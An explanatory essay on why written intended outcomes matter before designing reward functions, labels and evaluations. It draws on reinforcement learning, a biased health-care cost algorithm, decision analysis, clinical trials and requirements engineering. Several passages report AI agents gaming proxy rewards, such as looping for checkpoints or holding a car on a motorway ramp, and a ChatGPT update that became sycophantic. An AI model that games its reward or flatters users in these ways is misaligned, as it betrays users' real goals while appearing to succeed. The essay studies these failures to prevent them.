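# Writing down intended outcomes before designing reward functions and evaluations

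## Intended outcomes, proxies and specification errors

A reward function gives a learning agent a number for each step or outcome, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total as large as possible. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and people treat the score as a sign of how well an AI system reasons, writes code or avoids doing harm. In both cases the number is a proxy, a measurable substitute for something that nobody can compute directly. For example, a traffic planner wants people to get home quickly and safely, and a software company wants a useful chatbot, but the builder has to choose something measurable to put in the program instead. A specification error is a mismatch that allows a system to do well on the proxy while failing at what people wanted.

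One remedy is a written target, a statement of the intended outcome that is written before choosing any measure of it. Several fields have arrived at this remedy separately. Software engineers write requirements, psychologists define the attribute that a test should measure, and experimental scientists register their plans before they see results. It is less clear whether writing targets first reduces specification errors in AI, partly because the claim covers several benefits at once.

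### Why the number is a proxy

Many outcomes are constructs, attributes that no one can observe directly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of a school that wants "academic success" and counts graduations, and a hospital system that wants good care and counts readmissions. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) point out in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that engineers of recommender systems might want users to be better off, but optimise clicks or watch time because well-being is hard to measure. Benchmarks add a further gap between the outcome and its measure, since a finite list of questions has to represent an open-ended range of uses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's pre-release evaluations as a proxy for how useful a model is to its users.

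Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has exact terms for what happens next. At each time step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the reward function returns a number. The return is the sum of these rewards over a whole episode:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

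Suppose a designer wants a boat to finish a race. The reward function gives 2 points for each of three checkpoints and 10 points for crossing the finish line, which ends the episode. The checkpoints reappear after the boat passes, so a boat that circles can collect 2 points at every step indefinitely. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, racing to the finish has a return of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + 7.29 = 12.71, while circling has a return of 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20, so circling is optimal. The designer can fix this by raising the reward for finishing above 20, say to 25. But if someone later changes γ to 0.95, the return from circling rises to 40 and circling is optimal again. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar case in the video game CoastRunners, where an agent looped endlessly for checkpoint rewards and never finished the race.

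In the example, the designer prefers finishing to circling, but the reward function ranks circling higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. The reward values can differ from what the designer had in mind, because training on either of two reward functions that order all policies identically leads to the same optimal policies.

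In principle, a reward function can match the target exactly. In chess, where winning is the whole aim, a point for each win comes very close. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories of events, and prove that a reward function can express it if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires a judgement about every pair of prospects, and another rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But designers of most real tasks lack the complete set of preferences that the theorem starts from. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that in practice it is often better to think of the reward as a proxy for the objective than as its definition.

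### Predicting cost in place of need

A well-documented specification error in a deployed system comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run "care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use software to rank patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

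The software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but the label it was trained to predict was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. This choice seemed defensible, since sicker people tend to cost more and one purpose of the programmes is to save money. As a predictor of cost, the software also treated Black and White patients about equally. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

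Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and at that percentile Obermeyer and colleagues counted 4.8 active chronic conditions per Black patient against 3.8 per White patient. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure at a given score. They generated about $1,800 less in costs a year than equally sick White patients, because of barriers to access and, probably, differences in how doctors treated them. An algorithm that predicted spending accurately therefore ranked them as healthier than they were, and sick people lost places to healthier ones. In a simulation that swapped patients at the threshold until both groups were equally sick there, the Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to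 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same data with the same method, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
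| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others, but the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom row. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal risk scores fell by 84%.

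The new label shortened the chain of proxies, but a count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for need, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Need is in turn a proxy for how much a patient will benefit from the programme, which is what a hospital would ideally know. Health systems assume that the neediest patients will benefit most.

### Four kinds of specification error

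Specification errors come in many forms, but four kinds cover most of what designers run into.

- Something wanted is left out. In one of Pan and colleagues' simulations, an agent set pandemic restrictions to balance public health against the economy, and its reward ignored the political cost of acting before people saw any sign of illness.
- Something unwanted is counted. If a learned reward treats length as a sign of quality, training can produce longer answers that are no better, a possibility that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes.
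- The parts are combined wrongly. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for a ChatGPT model, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check.
- The proxy comes apart from the target once something optimises it. Average speed on a motorway goes with short journeys until an agent raises the average by keeping cars from joining.

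The kinds overlap. Medical spending leaves out untreated illness and also counts ease of access to care.

The motorway example is from Pan and colleagues, who wanted short commutes and rewarded average speed. Small models learned to merge a car from the on-ramp, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp for good, which kept the more numerous motorway cars moving fast. Of the nine faulty rewards they built, five led to worse true performance as agents became more capable, and in four of those the drop was sudden. In most cases the faulty reward and the true one were strongly correlated, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the problem.

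This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original observation in 1975. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect depends heavily on how the error is distributed. Write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is a discrepancy. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, picking the option with the highest M yields, on average, half the gain that M indicates, which is still better than picking at random. If the discrepancy instead has a much fatter tail than the goal, so that huge errors are more common than hugely good outcomes, the very highest scores come mostly from errors. Among those scores, M and G are negatively correlated, so selecting harder makes the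 result worse.

To test how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments and drew random pairs of reward functions. They took one of each pair as the true objective and used blends of the two as proxies. As they optimised the proxies harder, true performance peaked and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. People don't choose reward functions at random, so this figure is a poor guide to how often the effect occurs in practice. It does suggest that the effect doesn't require unusual conditions and that many imperfect proxies never produce it.

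### What writing first could do

The question is whether people who write down the outcome they want before choosing a reward function, label or benchmark end up with fewer or less harmful specification errors than they otherwise would. Writing the outcome down first could help in three ways, any of which could hold without the others. It could prevent errors by guiding the choice of proxy, expose errors by giving reviewers a standard to check the proxy against, or make it harder to change the standard quietly once results come in. Testing these requires separate comparisons of the proxies people choose with and without a written target, the errors reviewers catch, and how much the standard changes between plan and report.

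The health case is discouraging about prevention, because the software's stated goal was health need and its developers still trained it on cost. Zhang and Coston (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*. They asked 11 language models to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment, and wanted the code to predict a person's expected outcome without any intervention. Historical records mix this outcome with the effects of past decisions. For example, a child may have done well because the family received help, and a model trained on the raw records will then rate similar children as low-risk. One remedy, under suitable assumptions, is to train only on people who received no intervention.

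With no hint in the prompt, the six models in the initial test never handled this correctly in child welfare or health care, and five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. Success reached 99–100% when the prompt specified the target, the assumption needed to estimate it and the procedure. Because that prompt gave the method as well as the goal, the result is much stronger evidence for detailed instructions than for a bare statement of intent. However, the newer models nearly always succeeded with only a description of the intervention and the intended use. In 57% of their child-welfare responses to the prompt with no hint, the explanation acknowledged the effect of past decisions but the code did not account for it.

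There is a stronger case that writing down the intended outcome helps people find specification errors. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the software was wrong because they judged it against a goal; judged against its own label, it looked fine. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, a follow-up by researchers behind the study, calls the goal the "ideal target" and the label the "actual target", and advises organisations to record both for every algorithm they use. But a written goal helps find errors only if someone checks results against it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its flattering update, but no pre-release evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own".

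The reason to make a written outcome binding is that goals can drift towards whatever people can measure. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who were seeking loans, and wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team equated quality with whether a given dealer would finance the person. It had too little data on dealers' decisions, so it used credit scores instead, and then whether a score was above 500. The models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project. Afterwards, a business analyst said the project had failed because low credit scores were hard to tell apart, and no longer mentioned the quality of leads. A dated definition of "quality" would have left a record of this shift, though it could not have supplied the missing data.

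Changing the target can be reasonable, however. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care, most of whose work began from existing data. They routinely swapped one target for another when the first proved too hard to predict, or merged several into one. Some of their solutions would have been difficult to foresee at the start, and a strict rule against changing the target could have ruled those out along with changes made only for convenience.

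## Finding out what is wanted and putting it into words

A reviewer needs a good written target to check a proxy against. When writing one, people often start from what they can already measure, forget much of what they care about, and leave awkward cases undecided. Decision analysts, who study how to make complicated choices systematically, have developed ways to find out what people want, and medical statisticians have developed a strict format for stating it.

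### Separating ends from means

In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney argues that people usually make decisions backwards, listing possible solutions before asking what is good or bad about each. For example, people who drafted air pollution standards usually focused on parts per million of pollutants. If they had asked those affected what they cared about, they would also have heard about health, visibility and jobs.

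Keeney's alternative is to start from what people care about. Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking*, breaks the work into four steps:

1. Write a wish list of everything the decision should achieve.
2. Try to double the length of the list.
3. Look for more items by imagining a possible choice and asking what is good or bad about it, and by going through existing goals, constraints and mission statements.
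4. Ask of each item why it matters.

Keeney also rewrites each item as a verb and an object, so that "water quality" becomes "avoid pollution of the aquifer".

The last step separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve something else. In Keeney's example of an oil pipeline, one objective is to follow authorised safety procedures. This matters because it leads to sound construction, which prevents accidents. Accidents matter because they can kill people and damage the environment. They also shut the pipeline down, which raises repair costs and reduces revenue. Lives, the environment and money need no further justification in this decision, so they are the fundamental objectives.

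Keeney compares options on fundamental objectives alone, since adding a means objective counts the same benefit twice. Suppose a company scores two pipeline routes out of 10 for safety and for cost, with equal weight. Route A gets 8 for safety and 4 for cost, and Route B gets 5 and 8, so B wins 13 to 12. Someone then adds a score for construction quality, which matters here only because it affects safety. If A gets 8 and B gets 5, A wins 20 to 18, although the routes haven't changed.

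The boat that circled for checkpoints shows the same confusion in a reward function, since the designer rewarded both a means, passing checkpoints, and the end, finishing the race. Designers often have good reason to reward intermediate steps, which can speed up learning, but asking why each reward is there at least tells them which ones are means. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) builds a design procedure on this question, in which "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time".

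Whether an objective is an end or a means depends on who is deciding. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) point out that some students want knowledge for its own sake, while others want it only because it could raise their salary. A designer therefore can't sort other people's objectives without asking them.

### Objectives people leave out

People are bad at listing their own objectives. Bond and colleagues ran three studies in which business students wrote down everything that mattered to them in a real decision. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives and ticked the ones they considered relevant. They matched the ticked items to their own lists, and any item without a match was an objective they had left out.

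| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Many of the omissions were important. The executive students ranked their ten main objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these students, 35% had failed to list their own top objective, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. The students choosing internships also missed important objectives, even though they had a week to think, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult others. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 on average, against 7.4 for those they had listed.

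Keeney saw a similar pattern while advising Seagate, a disc drive manufacturer, on the objectives of its new software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, sent them written lists to correct, and merged the results into 39 objectives. The average executive had mentioned 14 of these, or 36%. The managers agreed that the merged list represented what the company wanted, but nobody checked whether each executive personally cared about all 39 objectives, so this is weaker evidence than the student studies.

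A master list can also suggest objectives to people, and some students may have ticked ones they would never have missed. But they didn't endorse everything, since an invented objective that the researchers added to the internship ratings scored only 2.9. The students also matched items generously, which made their own lists look more complete than they were. A larger gap in the evidence is that Bond and colleagues did not test whether the omissions led to worse decisions.

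In a second set of experiments, reported in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for prompts that would help people identify more of their objectives. They suspected that people consider too few categories of objective and give up too soon. In the largest experiment, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship. Each student then received one of six requests to add more. Five of these began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt.

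| Request | Average number added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list, with no warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Asking people only to check their work had almost no effect. The warning produced most of the improvement, and a numerical target helped further. Students rated the added objectives about as important as their original ones.

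A longer list is not always more complete, though. In another experiment, with 158 students, those given category headings from the start listed 12.7 objectives on average, compared with 9.2 for those given a blank page. Both groups then recognised an average of 7.9 objectives on the master list that they had missed. The headings had led people to write more specific objectives without making their lists more complete. The same may be true of some of the gains in the table.

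Seeing sample objectives made students' lists less complete. Those who saw four examples before they started missed 10.8 objectives on average, probably because the examples fixed their attention on similar items. A template with the first few lines filled in could have the same effect on a team writing a target for an AI system. Bond and colleagues recommend that each person first write a list alone and try to double it. The group can then merge and discuss the lists, which keeps everyone from following the first ideas they hear. People will still notice some objectives only when they see what a system does.

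A language model can supply another list with little effort. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, asked GPT-4o Mini for objectives in six policy and business decisions for which decision analysts had already published careful sets. They scored the results from 1 to 7 on nine properties. The objectives were easy to understand, with a median score of 6.25, but the sets scored only 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. The lists for evacuating large buildings, for example, left out the risks to rescuers, though Keeney still thought these lists were "better than most individuals could create". The model also kept including means objectives even when prompted not to. In the two cases where the researchers combined step-by-step guidance with an expert critique, the scores for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 and 2.5 to 5. GPT-4o Mini was a small model even in 2024, so current models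 may leave out much less.

### Estimands in clinical trials

A team can list all its objectives and still leave the target vague. For example, two competent statisticians could turn "find out whether the drug works" into different questions with different answers. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and manufacturers, addressed this problem in a 2019 guideline called ICH E9(R1). The council asks trial teams to define an estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect they want to know, before they choose a method for estimating it. An estimand has five attributes, shown here for an invented diabetes trial.

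| Attribute | What the team must decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | What to compare with what | A new drug or a placebo, each added to usual care |
| Population | Whose outcomes matter | Adults with type 2 diabetes and high blood sugar |
| Variable | What to record for each patient | Whether blood sugar is on target after 26 weeks |
| Intercurrent events | How to treat events after the start of treatment that affect the outcome or its meaning | Some patients need an extra "rescue" drug |
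| Population-level summary | How to compare the groups | Difference in the percentage of patients on target |

The rescue drug shows why the fourth attribute needs an explicit decision. Suppose each group has 100 patients. On the new drug, 60 reach the target without rescue and 10 need rescue, 6 of whom then reach the target. On the placebo, 30 reach the target without rescue and 40 need rescue, 24 of whom then reach the target. If the team counts everyone who reaches the target, the result is 66% against 54%, a benefit of 12 percentage points. If it counts every patient who needed rescue as a failure, the result is 60% against 30%, a benefit of 30 points.

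Both answers are correct. The smaller figure is the effect of prescribing the drug in a health system where a rescue drug is available, and the larger is how much more often patients manage without rescue. A team could also ask what would have happened if no rescue drug had existed, but answering that from the records requires further assumptions. The prediction code in Zhang and Coston's study went wrong on a question of this type. People who test AI agents face a similar decision when an agent runs out of time or a human takes over halfway through.

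Trials often leave such decisions unstated. Suzie Cro and colleagues reviewed trials published in six leading general medical journals in 2020. They reported in the BMJ in 2022 that the precise question was unclear in most of them, mainly because readers couldn't tell how the researchers had dealt with intercurrent events. Teams had designed nearly all of these trials before the guideline came out, so the review shows the need for a format like this but doesn't show whether the format helps.

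### Writing goals and writing rewards

Someone who knows what they want still has to express it in a form a machine can use. Unlike a reward function, a goal describes only what should be true at the end. Goals seem easier for people without technical training to express, and *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tests whether they are.

In the main writing task, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. For each video, they tried to write a goal and a reward function that would produce the behaviour shown. To write a goal, they chose from a list of six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". To write a reward function, they filled in a table of scores for taking each action while each fact was true. The researchers compared the goals with a correct list, and for each reward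 function they computed the highest-scoring behaviour and compared it with the video.

Participants strongly preferred goals to reward functions. About 87% found goals easier, and reward functions took 1.8 times as long to write. But only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the reward functions. The most common mistake was to include a fact that was true only partway through the video. For instance, a participant might include "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve.

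Rani and colleagues then ran two follow-ups. In one, the videos used animations to show when a fact stopped being true. In the other, participants saw only the suitcase task and scored facts without having to consider actions.

| Version | Participants | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Animated videos | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts alone | 15 | 67% | 67% |

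These samples are too small to rank the two formats. With the animated videos, the difference is one answer out of 15. The marking in the main task also favoured reward functions, because a goal with something missing counted as wrong, while a reward function could count as correct even if it allowed other behaviour. Without those lenient cases, 38% of the reward functions were correct. The interface may well matter more than the format, since correct goals rose from 18% to 73% with a few animations, though with only five participants this is a rough estimate.

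The researchers had expected people to leave too much out. They call a specification underspecified if it permits unintended behaviour as well as the intended behaviour, and overspecified if it is correct but longer than necessary. In the main task, 36% of the reward functions were overspecified and 9% were underspecified. In both follow-ups, every correct answer was overspecified. Extra conditions can stop a system from finding a better solution.

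This result looks like the opposite of what Bond and colleagues found, but the tasks were different. Bond's students had to start from a blank page and work out what they wanted. Rani's participants had just watched the behaviour they had to describe and could choose from a short menu of facts, so they had little opportunity to forget anything and some temptation to include too much. A reward designer does both tasks, deciding what matters and then choosing from the available signals, and could easily make both mistakes.

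### What makes a statement usable

A usable target is testable, limited in scope, explicit about trade-offs and clear about who made the decisions. "Improve the commute" has none of these qualities. For the motorway where Pan and colleagues' agent kept a car on the ramp, a better target might be:

> On weekdays from 7 to 9 a.m., shorten the average journey time through this junction for everyone who uses it, including drivers waiting on the ramp. Do not increase injuries. Nobody should wait on the ramp for more than five minutes, even if this limit increases the average journey time. The city transport authority set the five-minute limit after consulting drivers and residents.

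The intended outcome is testable because an observer could tell whether a system had met it, even before anyone had chosen sensors or a reward function. A system that left a car on the ramp indefinitely would clearly fail. The outcome specifies hours, a place and a group of people, which limits its scope to things a traffic controller can affect. Reducing car ownership might be a good idea, but it would be a poor standard for judging this system.

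The five-minute limit settles a trade-off between the average driver and the unluckiest one. Keeney gives a harder example, asking whether it is worth $30 million to cut the yearly chance of an offshore platform failing from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the platform operates for 20 years, the money prevents 0.02 failures on average, so spending it makes sense only if avoiding one failure is worth at least $1.5 billion. A designer who combines safety and cost in one reward function has to put a price on safety. If the written target doesn't include that price, the designer will set it when choosing the weights, perhaps without noticing.

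It also matters who chose the trade-off. For a pipeline or an offshore project, Keeney would ask nearby communities, commercial fishermen and the company's own departments for their objectives, and would list each group's separately before combining them. The groups will often disagree, so somebody has to decide between them. Because the target names the transport authority, an engineer who finds the five-minute limit unworkable knows whom to ask, and has less excuse for changing it to ten without asking.

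## From requirement to specification in software engineering

A target such as "shorten the average journey time through this junction" describes traffic, but a computer at the junction can only read sensors and change signals. Somebody has to work out what the computer should do to shorten journeys. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that studies this step, has a precise account of how it can go wrong. Researchers have also tried to measure whether writing requirements down first is worth the effort.

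### Requirements, domain knowledge and specifications

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed the standard account in the 1990s. They separate three kinds of statement:

- The requirement, R, is a condition that people want to hold in the world.
- Domain knowledge, K, describes how the world behaves regardless of what the machine does.
- The specification, S, describes how the machine should behave, using only things it can sense or control directly.

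The engineer then has to show that

S, K ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from S and K together. If the machine meets its specification and the world behaves as assumed, people get what they wanted. R itself doesn't mention the machine. For requirements, Zave writes, the environment is not the most important thing but "the only thing".

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, illustrates the argument with a lift, using the letter E for what Zave and Jackson call K. The customer wants the lift to come to a floor when someone presses the button there. The machine can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor, so the engineer needs some facts about lifts:

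- With the motor on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- A floor's sensor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- After the motor switches off, a rising car travels another 8 inches and halts.

The specification for an upward journey is to switch the motor on, wait for the sensor at the right floor and switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches too low, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off, so it stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car travels 12 inches instead, it stops 3.75 inches too high and passengers trip, even though the software still meets its specification.

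Stating the requirement R separately from the specification can also reveal that no program could satisfy it. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lifts can't identify passengers, so no software could do this without new equipment. A reward designer has the same problem if nothing in the available data distinguishes the wanted outcome from an unwanted one.

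### Errors in domain knowledge

A widely taught aircraft example shows how correct software can produce a dangerous result. Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing but is dangerous in the air, so the software has to know when the plane is on the runway. The engineers' argument has four parts:

- R: Reverse thrust is available if and only if the plane is moving along the runway.
- K₁: The wheel sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
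- K₂: The wheels are turning if and only if the plane is moving along the runway.
- S: The software makes reverse thrust available if and only if the sensors send pulses.

R follows from S, K₁ and K₂. But on a very wet runway the tyres can slide on a film of water without turning, which makes K₂ false. The plane is then on the runway, but the sensors send no pulses, so the pilot can't use reverse thrust. The example simplifies a 1993 accident in Warsaw, in which an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway, began braking late and ran off the end.

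The error was in K. The requirement was right, the logic was valid and the program met its specification, so no test of the program against S would have found anything wrong. The engineers could have found the mistake only by questioning K₂ or by trying the system on a wet runway. Once they correct K₂, R no longer follows and they need a different specification. They might add a sensor for weight on the landing gear, but that would rely on another assumption, that a plane on the ground always presses firmly on its wheels.

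In *From Worlds to Machines*, the requirements engineering researcher Axel van Lamsweerde describes a similar case, in which an electronic handbrake releases when the engine speeds up, because a driver who wants to move off presses the accelerator. The engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so a parked car could roll away. The American care-management software that ranked patients by predicted cost fits the same pattern.

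| System | What people want (R) | What the software uses (S) | Assumption that fails (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Reverse thrust on the runway and nowhere else | Pulses from the wheels | Wheels always turn when the plane is moving along the runway |
| Handbrake | Release when the driver wants to move off | Rising engine speed | The engine speeds up only when the driver wants to move off |
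| Care management | Extra care for the sickest patients | Predicted medical spending | Equally sick patients cost about the same |

In these terms, a proxy is something S can use, and K has to contain the reason for believing that the proxy tracks R. This helps explain why a stated goal didn't prevent the health-care error. The developers had a version of R, but R alone doesn't show what is wrong with using cost. Using cost relied on the assumption that equally sick patients cost about the same, which a doctor or health economist could have challenged before anyone trained a model.

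Some assumptions need closer monitoring than others. Van Lamsweerde separates laws of nature from hypotheses about how people will use a system, such as "handbrakes are never used below –50°", and from expectations about what people will do, such as pressing the accelerator to start. Jackson adds that K has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, which is hard to predict when traffic or human habits are involved. Reward functions make this harder because an agent can search for ways to break the link, as the agent in Pan and colleagues' motorway simulation did.

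### Deriving specifications and metrics from goals

KAOS, a method van Lamsweerde helped develop, organises this reasoning as a tree of goals. Engineers ask "why?" of a statement to find the goal above it, much as Keeney does in value-focused thinking, and "how?" to find the subgoals below it. For example, engineers who ask why the handbrake should release when the engine speeds up find the real goal, which is to release it when the driver wants to move off. If they then ask how else to achieve that goal, they find alternatives such as a button or a spoken command.

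The engineers keep asking "how?" until they can assign each subgoal to a single person, device or program. At every level, they check that the subgoals and the domain knowledge together guarantee the goal above. Each branch of the tree therefore has the same form as S, K ⊢ R on a smaller scale, and a reviewer can challenge one branch without understanding the whole system.

Victor Basili's Goal-Question-Metric method applies similar reasoning to measurement. A team first writes a goal that names the thing it is studying, the purpose, the quality that matters and the point of view. It then writes questions that would show whether it is meeting the goal, and chooses metrics only to answer those questions. For a motorway junction, one line of the derivation might be:

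- Goal: Assess the traffic controller, in order to shorten journeys, from the viewpoint of everyone who arrives at the junction.
- Question: How long do drivers take to get through after they arrive?
- Metric: Average minutes from arrival to exit for every driver who arrives, including the time so far of anyone still waiting.

Suppose 90 cars arrive on the motorway and 10 on the ramp at the start of an hour. If the controller lets the ramp cars merge, the motorway cars take 3 minutes and the ramp cars take 4, so the average is 3.1 minutes. If it holds the ramp cars for the whole hour, the motorway cars take only 2 minutes, but the average over all 100 drivers, including the ramp cars' wait, is already 7.8 minutes. A metric that counted only completed journeys would fall from 3.1 to 2 and make holding the ramp cars look like an improvement. The word "everyone" in the goal rules that metric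 out. The chosen metric still depends on the assumption in K that the sensors detect every waiting car.

### The cost of late fixes

Barry Boehm made the best-known argument that all this analysis is worth the time it takes, drawing on data from large projects in the 1970s. He estimated that a mistake in the requirements could cost up to 100 times as much to fix after delivery as at the start, though closer to 5 times as much for small systems. Changing a sentence in the requirements takes minutes, but after delivery a team may also have to change the design, code, tests and manuals that depend on it.

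More recent data do not show this effect in general. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in what they believed was the largest study of the question. Resolving an issue in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than resolving it soon after it arose. They concluded that a process for finding issues sooner has no guaranteed return on investment.

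Boehm's argument may still hold for some projects, since Menzies and colleagues rejected only the claim that it holds for all. They measured the effort of making the fix, not any harm the error does before someone finds it. In the care-management case, choosing a new label was fairly easy, but sick patients had already missed out on places in the programme because of the old one. How bad it is to fix a reward function late depends on what the system does in the meantime and how much retraining costs. Neither Boehm nor Menzies and colleagues compared teams that wrote requirements first with teams that didn't.

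### Writing tests before code

Experiments on test-driven development come closer to that comparison. *Causal Factors, Benefits and Challenges of Test-Driven Development* (2021) describes the method: the programmer writes an automated test for a small piece of functionality, watches it fail and then writes just enough code to pass it. In test-last development, the programmer writes the code first. A test states only part of what someone wants, but researchers can ask people to write it before or after the code and compare the results.

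In an experiment published in 2005, Hakan Erdogmus and colleagues had one group of students write tests before code and another write the code first. The test-first group wrote more tests, and students who wrote more tests tended to be more productive. However, the test-first group's programs were no better on average.

Test-driven development also encourages programmers to work in short cycles, so any benefit could come from those cycles rather than from writing tests first. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016), by Davide Fucci and colleagues, examined the two factors separately, using 82 records of how 39 professionals carried out programming tasks. Shorter and more even cycles were associated with better code and higher productivity, while the order of tests and code had no important influence. These are correlations, and they may reflect skilled programmers working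 in steadier steps.

The results are a reason not to assume that order matters in itself. They provide less evidence about the value of a written target, because the experiments varied when participants wrote the checks, and participants in both conditions already had a description of what to build.

### Requirements in prompts

People who use language models often start without any such description, and the prompt may be the only place where they state what they want. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024) describes a randomised experiment on whether people can learn to do this better. Thirty novices learned either to write clear and complete requirements or to use conventional prompting techniques, such as giving the model a role. The requirements group improved by 20% between the tests before and after training, and the other group improved by 1%. Automatic prompt optimisation could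 not close the gap between the groups, and better requirements correlated with better outputs.

This is direct evidence that stating requirements fully improves results, though from a small sample. Everyone had to write a prompt before seeing the model's answer, so the experiment shows the benefit of stating requirements more completely, not of stating them earlier.

### Specifications for coding agents

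Coding agents are language-model systems that plan, write and test software with little supervision. Many developers now have an agent work from a written specification, a practice called spec-driven development. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports specification files in more than 73,000 public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, almost all of them added since the start of 2025.

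The most informative test compares writing a specification with being given a correct one. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 500 real software issues, mostly short and often vague descriptions of a problem. The agent worked under three conditions: from the issue alone, after writing its own specification, or with a correct specification provided. The researchers ran hidden tests on each fix, then looked for inputs on which it behaved differently from the known correct fix. The table shows the results for specifications in structured plain language.

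| What the agent worked from | Passed the hidden tests | Also survived the search for errors |
|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| The issue and its own specification | 84.2% | 57.2% |
| The issue and a correct specification | 97.8% | 80.0% |

Receiving a correct specification helped the agent much more than writing its own, which made almost no difference. The same was true of formal specifications, which state the intended behaviour in a mathematical language so that software can prove whether code satisfies it. The agent passed the hidden tests on 84–86% of issues when it wrote its own formal specifications, and on 94–96% when it received correct ones.

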